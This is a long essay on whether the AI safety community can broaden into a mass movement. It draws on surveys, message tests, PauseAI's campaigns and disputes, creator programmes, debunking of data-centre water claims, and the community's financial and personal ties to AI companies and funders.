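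People who want the AI safety community to broaden often cite a figure from Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic, a nonprofit that tries to make AI a public priority, announced that women were "2.2 times more concerned" than men. It didn't define the ratio, which might compare the shares of women and men who were very worried, or something else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which used the same survey, said more cautiously that women and people on lower incomes were "substantially more concerned" than respondents in general. Several independent surveys have also found that women are more concerned than men, but the figure of 2.2 is too vague to rely on.

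The community leans left, so it is politically closer to Democrats, who are the most worried about AI. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The community should find it easier to invite Democrats. But many Republicans are worried too, and there are too few effective altruists on the right to invite many of them personally.

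### Whether outsiders worry about the same thing

A person can worry about AI without worrying about extinction, so comparing surveys that ask about different worries can mislead. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, readers of the ACX blog at first appeared less worried about AI than the American public. The author then noticed that the national survey had asked about AI taking people's jobs, whereas the blog's survey had asked about existential risk.

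Trippenbach and colleagues tested which dangers would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average and those about children also did very well, while those about existential risk came last.

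In the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Those are also the people a young community with many campus groups can most easily meet. The paper's abstract is slightly bleaker, putting existential risk at the bottom "across all demographics", and Transformer repeated this.

This kind of test forces people to choose, so a theme can rank low even if they find all six alarming. In the five-country survey, about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and 57% were concerned about jobs. A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, although they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Many outsiders evidently share the community's fear,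 but most would sign up more readily for a different reason.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that members of the community are unusual in being able to hear that they might die and respond by acting. This is speculation, as they acknowledge that nobody has tested the psychology directly for AI. It fits with how people enter the field, since someone who finds the extinction argument unbearable or silly is unlikely to keep reading about it. The community may therefore be unrepresentative in temperament as well as in age or sex, and the difference in temperament would be harder to notice in a survey.

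Family life may also separate the two groups. Messages about children did especially well with women and with people over 65 who had adult children. A typical LessWrong user has no children. People without children can care about other people's, but they are less likely to discuss the subject with other parents at the school gate.

### The publics nearest to the community

Organizers can start with the people most likely to act rather than the most worried, and the community is better placed to do this. Seismic sorted its respondents into twenty groups based on which statement they chose in each of fifteen opposed pairs. It then looked for groups that were both concerned about some aspect of AI and likely to take civic action.

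One such group, which Seismic calls Tech-Positive Urbanites, would number about 20 million people across the five countries. They tend to be highly educated and politically engaged, use AI enthusiastically and go to protests much more often than average. Most have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical ones. An AI safety researcher probably knows dozens of people like this. Another group, the World Guardians, would number about 31 million. They are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. Six in ten think AI has too little regulation.

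The community could probably recruit several times its present size from these groups without reaching people very different from its current members, but it would have to talk about what worries them. Tech-Positive Urbanites are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job, and in focus groups they talked about rich people seeing only money in AI. A movement limited to these groups would also be mostly educated and white-collar, so a senator from a rural state could safely ignore it.

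### People with the most at stake

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the American left at Humans First, gives a different reason to look beyond the community's acquaintances. Organizers on the left try to build campaigns around the people a problem affects most because, McCoy told Transformer, "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest." Transformer's examples are graduates from families without degrees who can't find work, women humiliated with faked sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi. It says such people are the least represented in AI safety.

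The reasoning is plausible, because a student who joins out of interest can move on to another cause, while someone who has lost their trade to AI has to live with the loss. Recruits may also look for evidence that a group understands people like them. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety, asked in an interview with the publication Transformer, "how do you know how I feel?" Someone in the same position is likely to answer that more convincingly than an expert.

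But stakes depend on what people believe, and AI safety researchers believe theirs are enormous. When 59 leaders and thinkers in the field answered a survey in February 2026, their median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Anyone who believes this has as much reason to persist as a content moderator, which may help explain why the field kept going for years when few people listened. But a new recruit who doesn't share that belief, such as a warehouse worker who thinks the probability is 1%, needs another reason to come back next month.

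People also give time or money to movements whose success wouldn't benefit them directly. In the 1970s, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald named these supporters conscience constituents. Most of the Freedom Summer volunteers were conscience constituents, since they were white students from the North who didn't need help registering to vote. Some of them were still politically active two decades later, so people with less at stake don't necessarily give up sooner.

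AI researchers would benefit as much as anybody from a movement that prevented extinction. Many of them are conscience constituents on lost jobs or abusive images, meaning they support the cause without standing to benefit directly. They still have a good deal to offer, including money. More than a quarter of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named donating as their main way of doing good, and a movement of warehouse workers would need money for staff and meeting rooms.

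McCarthy and Zald also warned that outside supporters often care about many things and may leave for another cause. They expected particular tension in organizations that put these supporters in the same local chapters as the people who stand to benefit. In an AI chapter funded by its machine-learning engineers, for example, call-centre workers might want a ban on automated dismissals while the engineers might want an international treaty.

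### Whether the founders' make-up lasts

Conscience constituents show that a movement can gain a lot from people who don't resemble its intended members, but not whether such people can start a movement that later becomes broad. Transformer cites climate change, which scientists discussed among themselves before it became a worldwide cause. That proves it can happen, but a famous success is a poor guide to how often it does. A fair test would also have to include movements that stayed small. If their founders were equally educated, then founders' education would not predict whether a movement later becomes broad.

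Singh complains that people in AI safety rarely do anything without firm proof that it will work. No such proof exists for diversifying the field, because nobody has yet tried it on a large scale. Effective altruism, however, has a decade of survey data. Women made up 22.5% of EA Survey respondents in 2014 and 26.3% in 2024, after reaching almost 30% in 2018. The white share changed faster, falling from 83.4% in 2018 to 75% in 2024. The median age rose from 25 to 31, as one would expect if many of the same people had stayed and grown older. Effective altruism recruited heavily at leading universities and never tried to enlist the general public, so its record is only a warning about what happens without such an effort.

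People's tendency to associate with others of their own sex probably can't by itself explain why the share of women has changed so little. Suppose 65% of each person's contacts are of the same sex, and a group starts with 76% men, as effective altruism did in 2014. If members invite contacts at random and women accept as often as men, men will make up 58% of the people they recruit and about 52% of the people those recruits bring in, which is almost an even split. If men are twice as likely to accept, though, both figures are about 73%, and the group stays near that level indefinitely.

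Recruiters who want a broader movement should therefore look at whom they invite, who accepts and who stays. Women make up a larger share of effective altruism's newer members than of its longer-standing ones. That could mean the movement has become better at recruiting women, or that women leave sooner. Conservatives may also leave sooner. Of 79 people on the right or centre-right who took the survey in 2022, 85% didn't appear among the traceable respondents in 2024, compared with 75% of those on the left or centre-left. But 79 is a small sample, and some of the missing people may have taken the later survey with a different email address.

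In the 2024 survey, women were more likely than men to be pursuing community building, communications or the skills of running organizations, while men were more likely to choose research or earning to give. Organizers drawn from the people already inclined towards such work would probably be a more gender-balanced group than the alignment researchers.

Sherman proposes that the movement build "an army of surrogates who are regular people" and who would talk to their own communities. Even a handful of them could extend its reach considerably. If a nurse and a programmer each have 150 contacts, and the movement already reaches a tenth of the nurse's and nine-tenths of the programmer's, the nurse brings in 135 new people and the programmer brings in 15.

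## How the community argues and how campaigns speak

Effective altruists and rationalists habitually say how sure they are, point out mistakes even when an ally makes them, admit their own, and ask for good evidence before they act. These habits suit people who are trying to work out what is true, but a campaign has to get large numbers of people to act together. That is easier if they all repeat one demand, know who opposes them, feel strongly and stay loyal to each other.

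### Doubt, retractions and proof

A slogan has little room to express doubt. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Elmore discussed pause campaigns with Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. One participant cited an old rule of thumb that a large audience takes in about five words, and suggested that since "PauseAI" uses two, the other three could be "but not sure". Another called this "a terrible idea". Participants agreed more about specifying which AI to pause, as in "Pause God-like AI", but one worried that qualifiers would confuse people who basically had the right idea, and another replied that this might be the point in dispute.

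Protesters hedge too. Transformer cites a demand that chief executives commit to pausing AI development if everyone else does. The condition is sensible because a company that stopped alone might fall behind, but a passer-by has to understand that problem before the demand makes sense. A sign at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID". Few people outside the industry would recognize the allusion to the reason OpenAI's board gave for firing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

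One frustrated supporter counted nine emails about AI safety in a week, averaging 2,699 words. The same person thought the title of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was the right sort of sentence, and that the community had wasted it by explaining in public that matters weren't so simple. But many people in the field don't think everyone would certainly die, as the median estimate of 25% among its leaders suggests. Message discipline would have required many of them to repeat something they didn't believe, or at least keep quiet about their doubts.

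Admitting a factual mistake probably harms a campaign less than dropping a demand. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, an online discussion, a critic linked to a video of protesters chanting "OpenAI sucks!" and calling the head of Google DeepMind reckless, and found this juvenile. The critic had also claimed that protesters called executives evil, but conceded having perhaps misremembered after someone pointed out that the video didn't show this. Elsewhere a commenter accused PauseAI of disrupting a talk, then deleted the accusation after checking with a friend and finding that Stop AI had done it. Both retractions stopped a damaging rumour about a protest group. A campaign can correct facts like these without confusing anyone, but followers who have spent a year repeating a demand will find it harder to drop.

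The wish for proof causes more trouble. Akshyae Singh complained, in the context of making the movement more diverse, that people in the field want "absolute concrete proof" before acting. Elmore met a similar demand when raising money. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore recalls answering very demanding questions for a vote on how to share out donations, ranking well and still missing out on the prize money. A commenter then asked for figures on what PauseAI US had won and at what cost and, if there were none, asked why Elmore was so confident. It is fair for a donor to ask this, but nobody can measure the results of a campaign that hasn't happened. Elmore also accuses effective altruists of staying away from protests and then dismissing the protests because the crowds are small.

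Elmore's earlier remark that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting" supports this complaint. If they dislike protests in general, their absence is weak evidence of how the public would respond to one. Elmore gives some history behind the dislike in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, recalling that the field had avoided seeking popular support because it thought the public didn't understand the issue and politicians would think its advocates were crazy. When opinion seemed to shift, Elmore expected others to change course too, but few did. Funders could compromise with her by paying for a six-month campaign and agreeing beforehand what result would justify another six months.

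### Correcting residents about water

Opponents of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are obvious allies for anyone who wants to slow AI down. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that campaigners in North Carolina have helped to pass at least 17 temporary local bans, and calls the buildings "energy-hungry" and "water-guzzling". A residents' coalition in the Arizona desert uses the slogan "Not One Drop", according to Truthout's *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers*.

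Some of the claims about water are badly wrong. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in the bestseller *Empire of AI* that a planned data centre in Chile could need over a thousand times as much water as the local population. Undark (2025) reported that this figure was about a thousand times too high because of a unit error. Andy Masley, who then led an effective altruist group in Washington, found the error, and Hao thanked him publicly. American data centres used 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, or about 48 million gallons a day, according to The Nation (2025). By Undark's figures, the country's 16,000 golf courses could use at least 1.6 billion gallons a day, over thirty times as much.

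National totals can also mislead, because people drink from local supplies. Even with the units corrected, the Chilean data centre would have needed more water than all the town's residents. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that water use is not a nationwide crisis but will be "a big problem" in places already short of water. The Nation reports that one Meta data centre accounts for about 10% of all water use in Newton County, Georgia, and that nearby homeowners believe its construction damaged their wells.

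In *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use*, Masley accuses a potential ally by name of blurring the difference between building a data centre and running one, and says that no data centre's operation has ever raised local water costs or limited residents' access to groundwater. According to a summary of the podcast episode *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026), however, large building projects do occasionally disrupt nearby supplies.

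Suppose a resident of Newton County tells a meeting that the data centre's cooling system has drained her well. An AI safety organizer who wants her support could correct her, as Masley might, or let the claim pass. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground?* doesn't consider a moratorium good policy but would tolerate parts of one to strengthen the opposition to AI. It prefers an alliance with residents to praising data centres while trying to sell residents technical regulation. The organizer could also campaign on something else. *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?* points out that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on data-centre construction in December 2025, he talked about jobs and inequality and left out the environment.

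In conversation, the organizer may be able to support the resident and still be honest. She could say that there's a good chance construction damaged the well, that the cooling system probably didn't, and that the company should pay to have the water tested. The resident would still have a grievance and somebody to hold responsible. It would be harder for the organizer to march behind a banner about water-guzzling data centres, because a slogan that short has no room to separate the effects of construction from those of cooling.

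Correcting people may not change their position much. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, whose author wants more data centres in America, puts local opposition at 75% and says factual arguments move it by only a few percentage points. It quotes Jasmine Sun, who talked to residents and kept hearing "I don't believe them", whether the subject was cooling, taxes or jobs. If this is right, a correction is unlikely to break up the opposition, but it may make the organizer sound like the company. An industry group has already shared one of Masley's posts approvingly. One advocate of grassroots work thinks such corrections strike people as another lecture about the ignorance of the masses. The advocate would still make them, but only while acknowledging residents' wider complaints about the companies.

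Masley also worries that the demand itself is wrong. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Voters might still see the ban as the toughest position on AI and lose interest in regulating the models. Masley says he is "pretty deeply unsure" about all this, and that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be worth having.

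### Whether a movement can keep one demand

Anton Leicht generalized this worry in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He argued that people join a movement for its broad ideas and specific demands, and judge its success by whether it wins those demands. Changing a demand can therefore feel like a betrayal and split the group. But useful AI policy has to change, because it depends on how good Chinese models are, whether companies use their computing power to train models or to run them, and other such conditions. A movement that had asked for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand two years later.

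Leicht mainly compares an AI movement to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. That campaign united people with very different complaints around one policy, but they didn't move on together to another issue, as the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum suggest. Road-safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everybody can count deaths, but an AI movement's leaders would struggle to show members why they should switch, since nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. If the leaders keep the demand vague, a politician can satisfy the movement with a law that does nothing for safety.

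PauseAI agrees that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies, so it gives members one clear demand they can defend, a pause under a binding international treaty. It leaves the drafting to policy groups such as ControlAI and MIRI. This answers much of Leicht's objection. The word "pause" doesn't specify a technical threshold, so specialists can revise the threshold without changing the campaign's demand. Members can also see a treaty being signed, even if they can't see the risk fall.

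Popular demands can include technical details. A comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* points out that Sanders's moratorium bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws against the dangers of AI, a provision few people at a town meeting would have thought to ask for. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate groups can disagree about a lot because they share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. She wondered whether people worried about AI could ever agree on a shared goal.

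The arrangement is weaker if the policy has to change altogether. PauseAI says that a pause is only a means of preventing catastrophe and that it would back a better one. Its leaders may mean this, but volunteers who have given up their weekends for a pause might not follow them. Volunteers also want a pause for different reasons. A co-founder of the Australian chapter estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The chapter keeps its message to politicians focused on extinction, whereas someone who marched in London in February 2026 was disappointed that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned it. These differences matter once a government offers a compromise, because a member who wants a pause to protect jobs, for example, might accept a deal that protects them and lets the research continue.

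### Elmore and the naming of opponents

Most campaigns also need an opponent, and Elmore is unusually willing to name individuals. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), announced that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore commented "Sellout" and dismissed his long explanation as "grade A cope". *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* reports that its journalist had felt some understanding for Carlsmith and found Elmore's reaction clarifying, because it raised the question of whether that understanding was too forgiving.

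Others think Elmore has gone much too far. One of her targets says that she repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees attended, and compared him to a supporter of slavery. He adds that Yudkowsky spoke up against her attacks on Amanda Askell of Anthropic. He won't donate to PauseAI US while Elmore is there, though he still tells people with different priorities that it may deserve their money. An employee of PauseAI US replied that Elmore tells people it is morally wrong to join AI companies, and that she is correct. Another reader called this reply a dishonest deflection. A third liked many of Elmore's posts and thought it was useful to consider whether one was complicit, but doubted that her style was the best way to prompt people to do so.

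Elmore defends herself by arguing that the community's rules of debate protect it from criticism. She says in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that moderators of the Effective Altruism Forum reprimanded her the same week they featured one of her posts. She thinks readers treat justified disapproval as bad manners, and that growing public support for a pause will change their minds where arguments haven't. A sympathetic commenter agreed that polite, rational discussion had become a substitute for political action. Another thought an antagonistic tone would attract people who were tired of effective altruism.

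The same discussion shows the harm the tone can do. When a commenter said that posts like this pushed away potential supporters, Elmore accused him of threatening to stop caring about the problem. A former colleague defended him, saying he had made personal sacrifices to work on AI and had helped one of Elmore's staff argue for grassroots lobbying of Congress. Elmore answered that she wanted people to join because they believed in the work, not because she had been nice to them. But most people who join movements do so through someone they know and presumably like.

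Forum users are more divided about Elmore than hostile to her. One user checked her record and found that her posts on AI had generally scored well over about two years. A post that accused readers of selling out ended at only +3, but it drew 60 votes, so many users supported it.

It is unclear how this would help organize the general public, who have never heard of Carlsmith. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* doubts that they have even heard of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Shaming employees might make working at an AI company less respectable, which is a reasonable aim, but one within the field. A mass campaign would do better to name companies, or executives whom people recognize. It would also have to keep anger within limits, as the Center for AI Safety found when it parted ways with John Sherman over remarks about burning down AI labs.

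### What outside video creators said

Insiders who find it hard to speak simply and with feeling could recruit people who already do. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single video ControlAI paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million.

The Frame Fellowship, which Singh co-founded, trained creators in San Francisco from January to March 2026. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the programme's own account, says that Frame chose 11 fellows from over 150 applicants. In eight weeks they produced more than 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Frame looked for creators who wanted to cover AI safety, and its mentors included Miles and other people with channels on the subject. It didn't set out to change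 the message. Afterwards 60% of the fellows received money or contracts from organizations including ControlAI and Seismic, so many of them now have a financial reason to keep the message as it is.

"Plz Don't Kill Us", a bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026, was a better test. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free for a month in a conference centre popular with rationalists, and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day. MIRI paid part of the cost. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, the organizers tried very hard to persuade the creators that they didn't have to mention AI, and one organizer, Ronny Fernandez, said he would encourage videos that argued against taking extinction seriously.

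Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. The reporter can't have seen them all, since 60 people posting daily would make more than 1,800, and many of the popular ones had nothing to do with AI. But when fellows did talk about the danger, they seem to have changed the style far more than the message. At a protest that month, their posters read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE" and "WE WANT OUR GLORIOUS TRANSHUMANIST FUTURE BACK". Fernandez had expected some pressure to agree, because fellows might want to impress the people running the camp. The organizers had also chosen nearly everyone.

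The camp did bring the subject to new audiences. Avalon Warren, who has over 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about hair, make-up and fashion, made a video about a security breach involving OpenAI. But at the protest, Becca, an opera singer, felt the same "automatic ick" that her friends have about AI.

CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI and mentored the fellows, thinks the organizers' politics limit whom they can reach. They are mostly libertarians who would leave people alone in everything except building dangerous AI, so they don't offer a moral argument or an enemy. CJ told them to let go of the narrative but doubted that they would "let go of being right". The camp can't show whether giving up control of the narrative would work, because outsiders never controlled who took part or what the programme was for. A fairer test would be a union or parents' group with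 its own budget and the freedom to choose its creators and demands.

### What honesty might be worth

Accuracy can still draw a large audience if somebody entertaining supplies it. The most popular AI video from the camp that Transformer mentions was a correction. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, debunked false claims about data centres' water use on TikTok, followed up with a more nuanced video, and got more than 6 million views. Masley's long essay on the same subject had 452 likes. We can't tell from the views, however, whether anyone near a data centre changed their mind.

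Masley thinks honesty matters especially for people with an extreme message. Someone who hears that AI could end civilization has good reason to suspect a trick, and will stop listening if the speaker also exaggerates about water. He also thinks bad statistics would attract recruits who don't check claims. To his knowledge, no AI safety group spreads the false figures, and nobody senior has asked him to stop correcting them. The Carnegie Endowment called him the most influential debunker of data-centre myths when it had him on its podcast. He isn't entirely independent of the field. *A deep-dive on data centers*, published by Faster, Please!, notes that Coefficient Giving supports his writing. One reader who shares his commitment to honesty found it hard to argue that public debate rewards it, because people spread false stories about effective altruists anyway.

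A habit of criticism can also protect a movement from its own bad ideas. A PauseAI volunteer once suggested guidelines for ethical investors that would consider how much companies contribute to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative of another national chapter, who had worked on climate, warned that AI companies could use such a scheme to look responsible without changing anything, and gave examples of polluters that had done so. A group that valued loyalty above all might have adopted the idea before noticing the problem.

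Whether honesty helps to recruit people depends on how many more people an exaggeration attracts, how many of them find out, and how many then leave. As an invented example, suppose an inflated claim about water brings in 130 people for every 100 who would respond to an accurate one, and half of those who learn the truth quit. The inflated claim then keeps more people unless more than about 46% of them find out. People who think lying is wrong have a reason not to do it whatever the numbers are. So far, opposition to data centres has stayed very high despite the debunking, which suggests that campaigns haven't lost much support by using bad figures.

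Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply. They could send some residents an accurate leaflet inviting them to a meeting and send others an exaggerated one, send everyone a news report with the correct figures a month later, and count how many people from each group come to the next meeting. A third group could get the accurate leaflet with an added sentence about what experts still don't know, which would help show whether admitting uncertainty puts people off.

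## Ties to AI companies, officials and donors

People also judge speakers' honesty by who pays them. Many members of the AI safety community work at AI companies, live with people who do, or depend on donors who own shares in those companies. These ties bring information, access and money, but they can make it awkward to stand outside a company's office and demand that it stop. A passer-by who learns of the ties may also wonder whether the protester is sincere.

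Insiders have worried about this for years. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. When McLean asked what mistakes the field had made, nine said it relied too much on abstract, theoretical arguments. Eight found it too insular, for example because researchers published mainly on their own forums or dismissed people who work on AI ethics. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped to inspire all three. Three said the community was too cozy with these companies.

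McLean looked for senior people with varied opinions to interview, but nobody from MIRI was available. Not every interviewee discussed every subject, so more than three may have thought the field too cozy. The interviews can't show how common any of these views was.

One interviewee, the researcher Daniel Filan, said that if people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." The comparison works well for AI companies' founders but less well for their employees, because a climate scientist at an oil company can't make petrol harmless, whereas a safety researcher may be able to make an AI model less dangerous. Filan didn't treat the comparison as conclusive, and found it hard to tell whether pressure from inside or outside the companies achieves more.

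Elmore, whom McLean also interviewed, condemned "elite shady back-room deals", such as getting into powerful positions at AI companies to influence the values of the first artificial general intelligence. Transformer later attributed a complaint about back-room deals to Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, but his point was broader. He told McLean that the field seeks power in too many ways at once. It raises a lot of money, wants influence in companies and governments, keeps information secret, and favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants. Even if its motives are good, its behaviour looks to outsiders much like that of people who simply want power. Ngo thought the field should be more open and explain the risks to the public clearly. An organizer would face this problem early, because people deciding whether to give up their evenings have good reason to ask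 who is behind the group.

### Jobs at the companies

Safety researchers inside the companies have persuaded their employers to devote significant computing power to alignment, according to Transformer. These researchers also learn how a company tests its models and decides to release them, which would be useful information for a campaign. Many researchers think they need a company job to study the most advanced models, although some employees say they get little more access than academics do.

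In return, they give up some freedom to speak. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected the company to block a paper sometimes avoided the project. McLean notes that contracts also limit what staff can say about their employers, in some cases for life.

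People's jobs may also affect whom they are willing to oppose. Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy, where he learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. He told Transformer that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", even though all of them are in the same dangerous race.

The companies differ in their politics. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helps back Leading the Future, a network of political funds that started with over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose the others. People who want regulation have good reason to care about this difference, but it doesn't refute De Simone, because a company can support a safety law and still race to build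 technology it says is dangerous.

The two views lead to different campaigns. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful company will want to help it win arguments with the others, and may be dismayed by protests outside its office, like the one in San Francisco in March 2026. A campaign for a pause could still thank Anthropic for supporting a bill, but it also has to ask Anthropic to stop.

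### Friends, partners and housemates

Transformer reports that almost any AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers who work in the same office or at a leading AI company. Some researchers live with and date only each other. These ties have practical advantages. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said it is much easier to message someone you know than to vet a stranger. News also travels quickly, and an Anthropic employee may listen to a housemate's criticism after ignoring the same criticism from someone with a megaphone.

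McAdam found that ties to other participants drew people into Freedom Summer. Ties to a protest's targets probably discourage people from joining. A researcher with a friend at Anthropic has to consider that friendship before joining a crowd outside the company, even if the friend says nothing. Elmore says that pursuing PauseAI forced her to leave her job and eventually led her to lose the comforts of a community that had been like an extended family. Recruits from outside the field, such as bus drivers, may find it easier to oppose the companies in public because few of them would risk friendships by demanding a pause.

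Some personal ties also connect a funder to an AI company or a government office. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. People who spoke to Transformer generally thought that those involved handle such conflicts in good faith. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. None of these ties is scandalous, but an opponent could easily make them sound like a conspiracy.

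### Posts in government and think tanks

Government posts like Christiano's can help the field, because an official with technical training can tell whether a company's safety claims make sense and probably knows whom to call about them. But an official who must deal fairly with AI companies can hardly lead a march against one of them.

People at think tanks are freer to speak, though they too depend on access to lawmakers. Leicht worries that a popular campaign would lead the public to associate respectable AI safety organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters". If think-tank staff share this worry, they have a reason to avoid protests even when they agree with the demand. A campaign's best-informed sympathizers may therefore brief it privately but refuse to speak at its events.

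Access hasn't made the community widely trusted either. Transformer reports that a former Biden official told Politico that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the progressive senator, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". This is one official's impression. Elsewhere, according to Akshyae Singh, people mostly respond with "Who are you guys?" An organizer who is asked this can answer honestly before an opponent does, and should mention the ties to the companies.

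### Which funders have backed grassroots groups

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, with a presence in more than 15 countries. That total excludes PauseAI US, which raises its own funds. They expected PauseAI's money to last until October 2026, but the group was still able to hold its London march that November.

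Research groups get far more money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. That is about 38 times what PauseAI, an international protest movement, had spent in three years. In July, Coefficient Giving had given Epoch AI another $600,000 just for computing, as much as PauseAI's entire budget over those three years. The two organizations do very different work, so there is no reason to expect equal budgets.

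In 2023, Elmore asked Open Philanthropy to explore a pause as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. It declined, giving her reasons that she calls nonsensical. She believes it actually declined because it serves Anthropic's interests. Open Philanthropy's staff have publicly offered other explanations. One employee, speaking personally, was unsure what to make of Elmore and PauseAI. The employee liked a protest at which activists gave Meta's staff copies of a research paper, but feared that demanding a pause might backfire with the experts politicians trust, and that such activists sometimes overstate or simplify their claims.

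Another employee wrote that Open Philanthropy rejects the vast majority of proposals and that most outside guesses about its reasons are wrong. Open Philanthropy was so uncertain about what would reduce the risk that it mostly funded training and research instead of advocacy for particular measures. The same employee thought AI companies were creating enormous risks and that the organizations Open Philanthropy funded criticized them too rarely.

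These reasons could explain why a pause campaign got no money even if nobody at Open Philanthropy cared about Anthropic's success, but they don't rule out Elmore's explanation. A funder whose friends work at AI companies may sincerely conclude that a pause would backfire, partly because those friends would dislike it. A single refusal isn't enough for outsiders to distinguish the two explanations. If the funder supports public campaigns that criticize Anthropic but ask for something milder than a pause, it probably objects to the demand for a pause.

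Groups that talk mainly to policymakers have had trouble too. The Center for AI Policy, which promoted ambitious AI laws in Washington, has closed. It attributes the closure to its own hiring mistakes and to funders who set the bar for advocacy too high and preferred research. A general preference for research over advocacy may therefore explain at least some of the funding shortage, and it would affect protest groups even if they had never offended anyone.

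Other funders have been more willing. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000 to Elmore's group to raise public awareness and build community engagement. That would cover a fifth of the $1 million she hoped to raise for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported PauseAI US, but it gave the group nothing in its main 2024 round. The group then had only enough money to last until the end of that year. With so few large donors, one funder's decision can determine whether a protest group keeps its staff.

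### What Anthropic's share offering has changed

Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November 2026 offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company told prospective investors about the cost of its charitable commitments before the offering. If a thousandth of the founders' pledge went to grassroots groups, they would get $112 million, almost 190 times PauseAI's three-year total.

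So far the offering has changed expectations more than grants. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard reports that nobody is sure which causes the new donors will choose. Six days after the shares began trading, Gates wrote that grassroots groups needed money within weeks, not months, and warned that groups short of money can fall into a "scarcity mindset" and miss opportunities. Groups that have to wait until spring may also lose their organizers before then.

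Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who supply much of Coefficient Giving's money, invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved the stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but their charitable work might still have more to spend if Anthropic does well, depending on what the nonprofit does with the shares.

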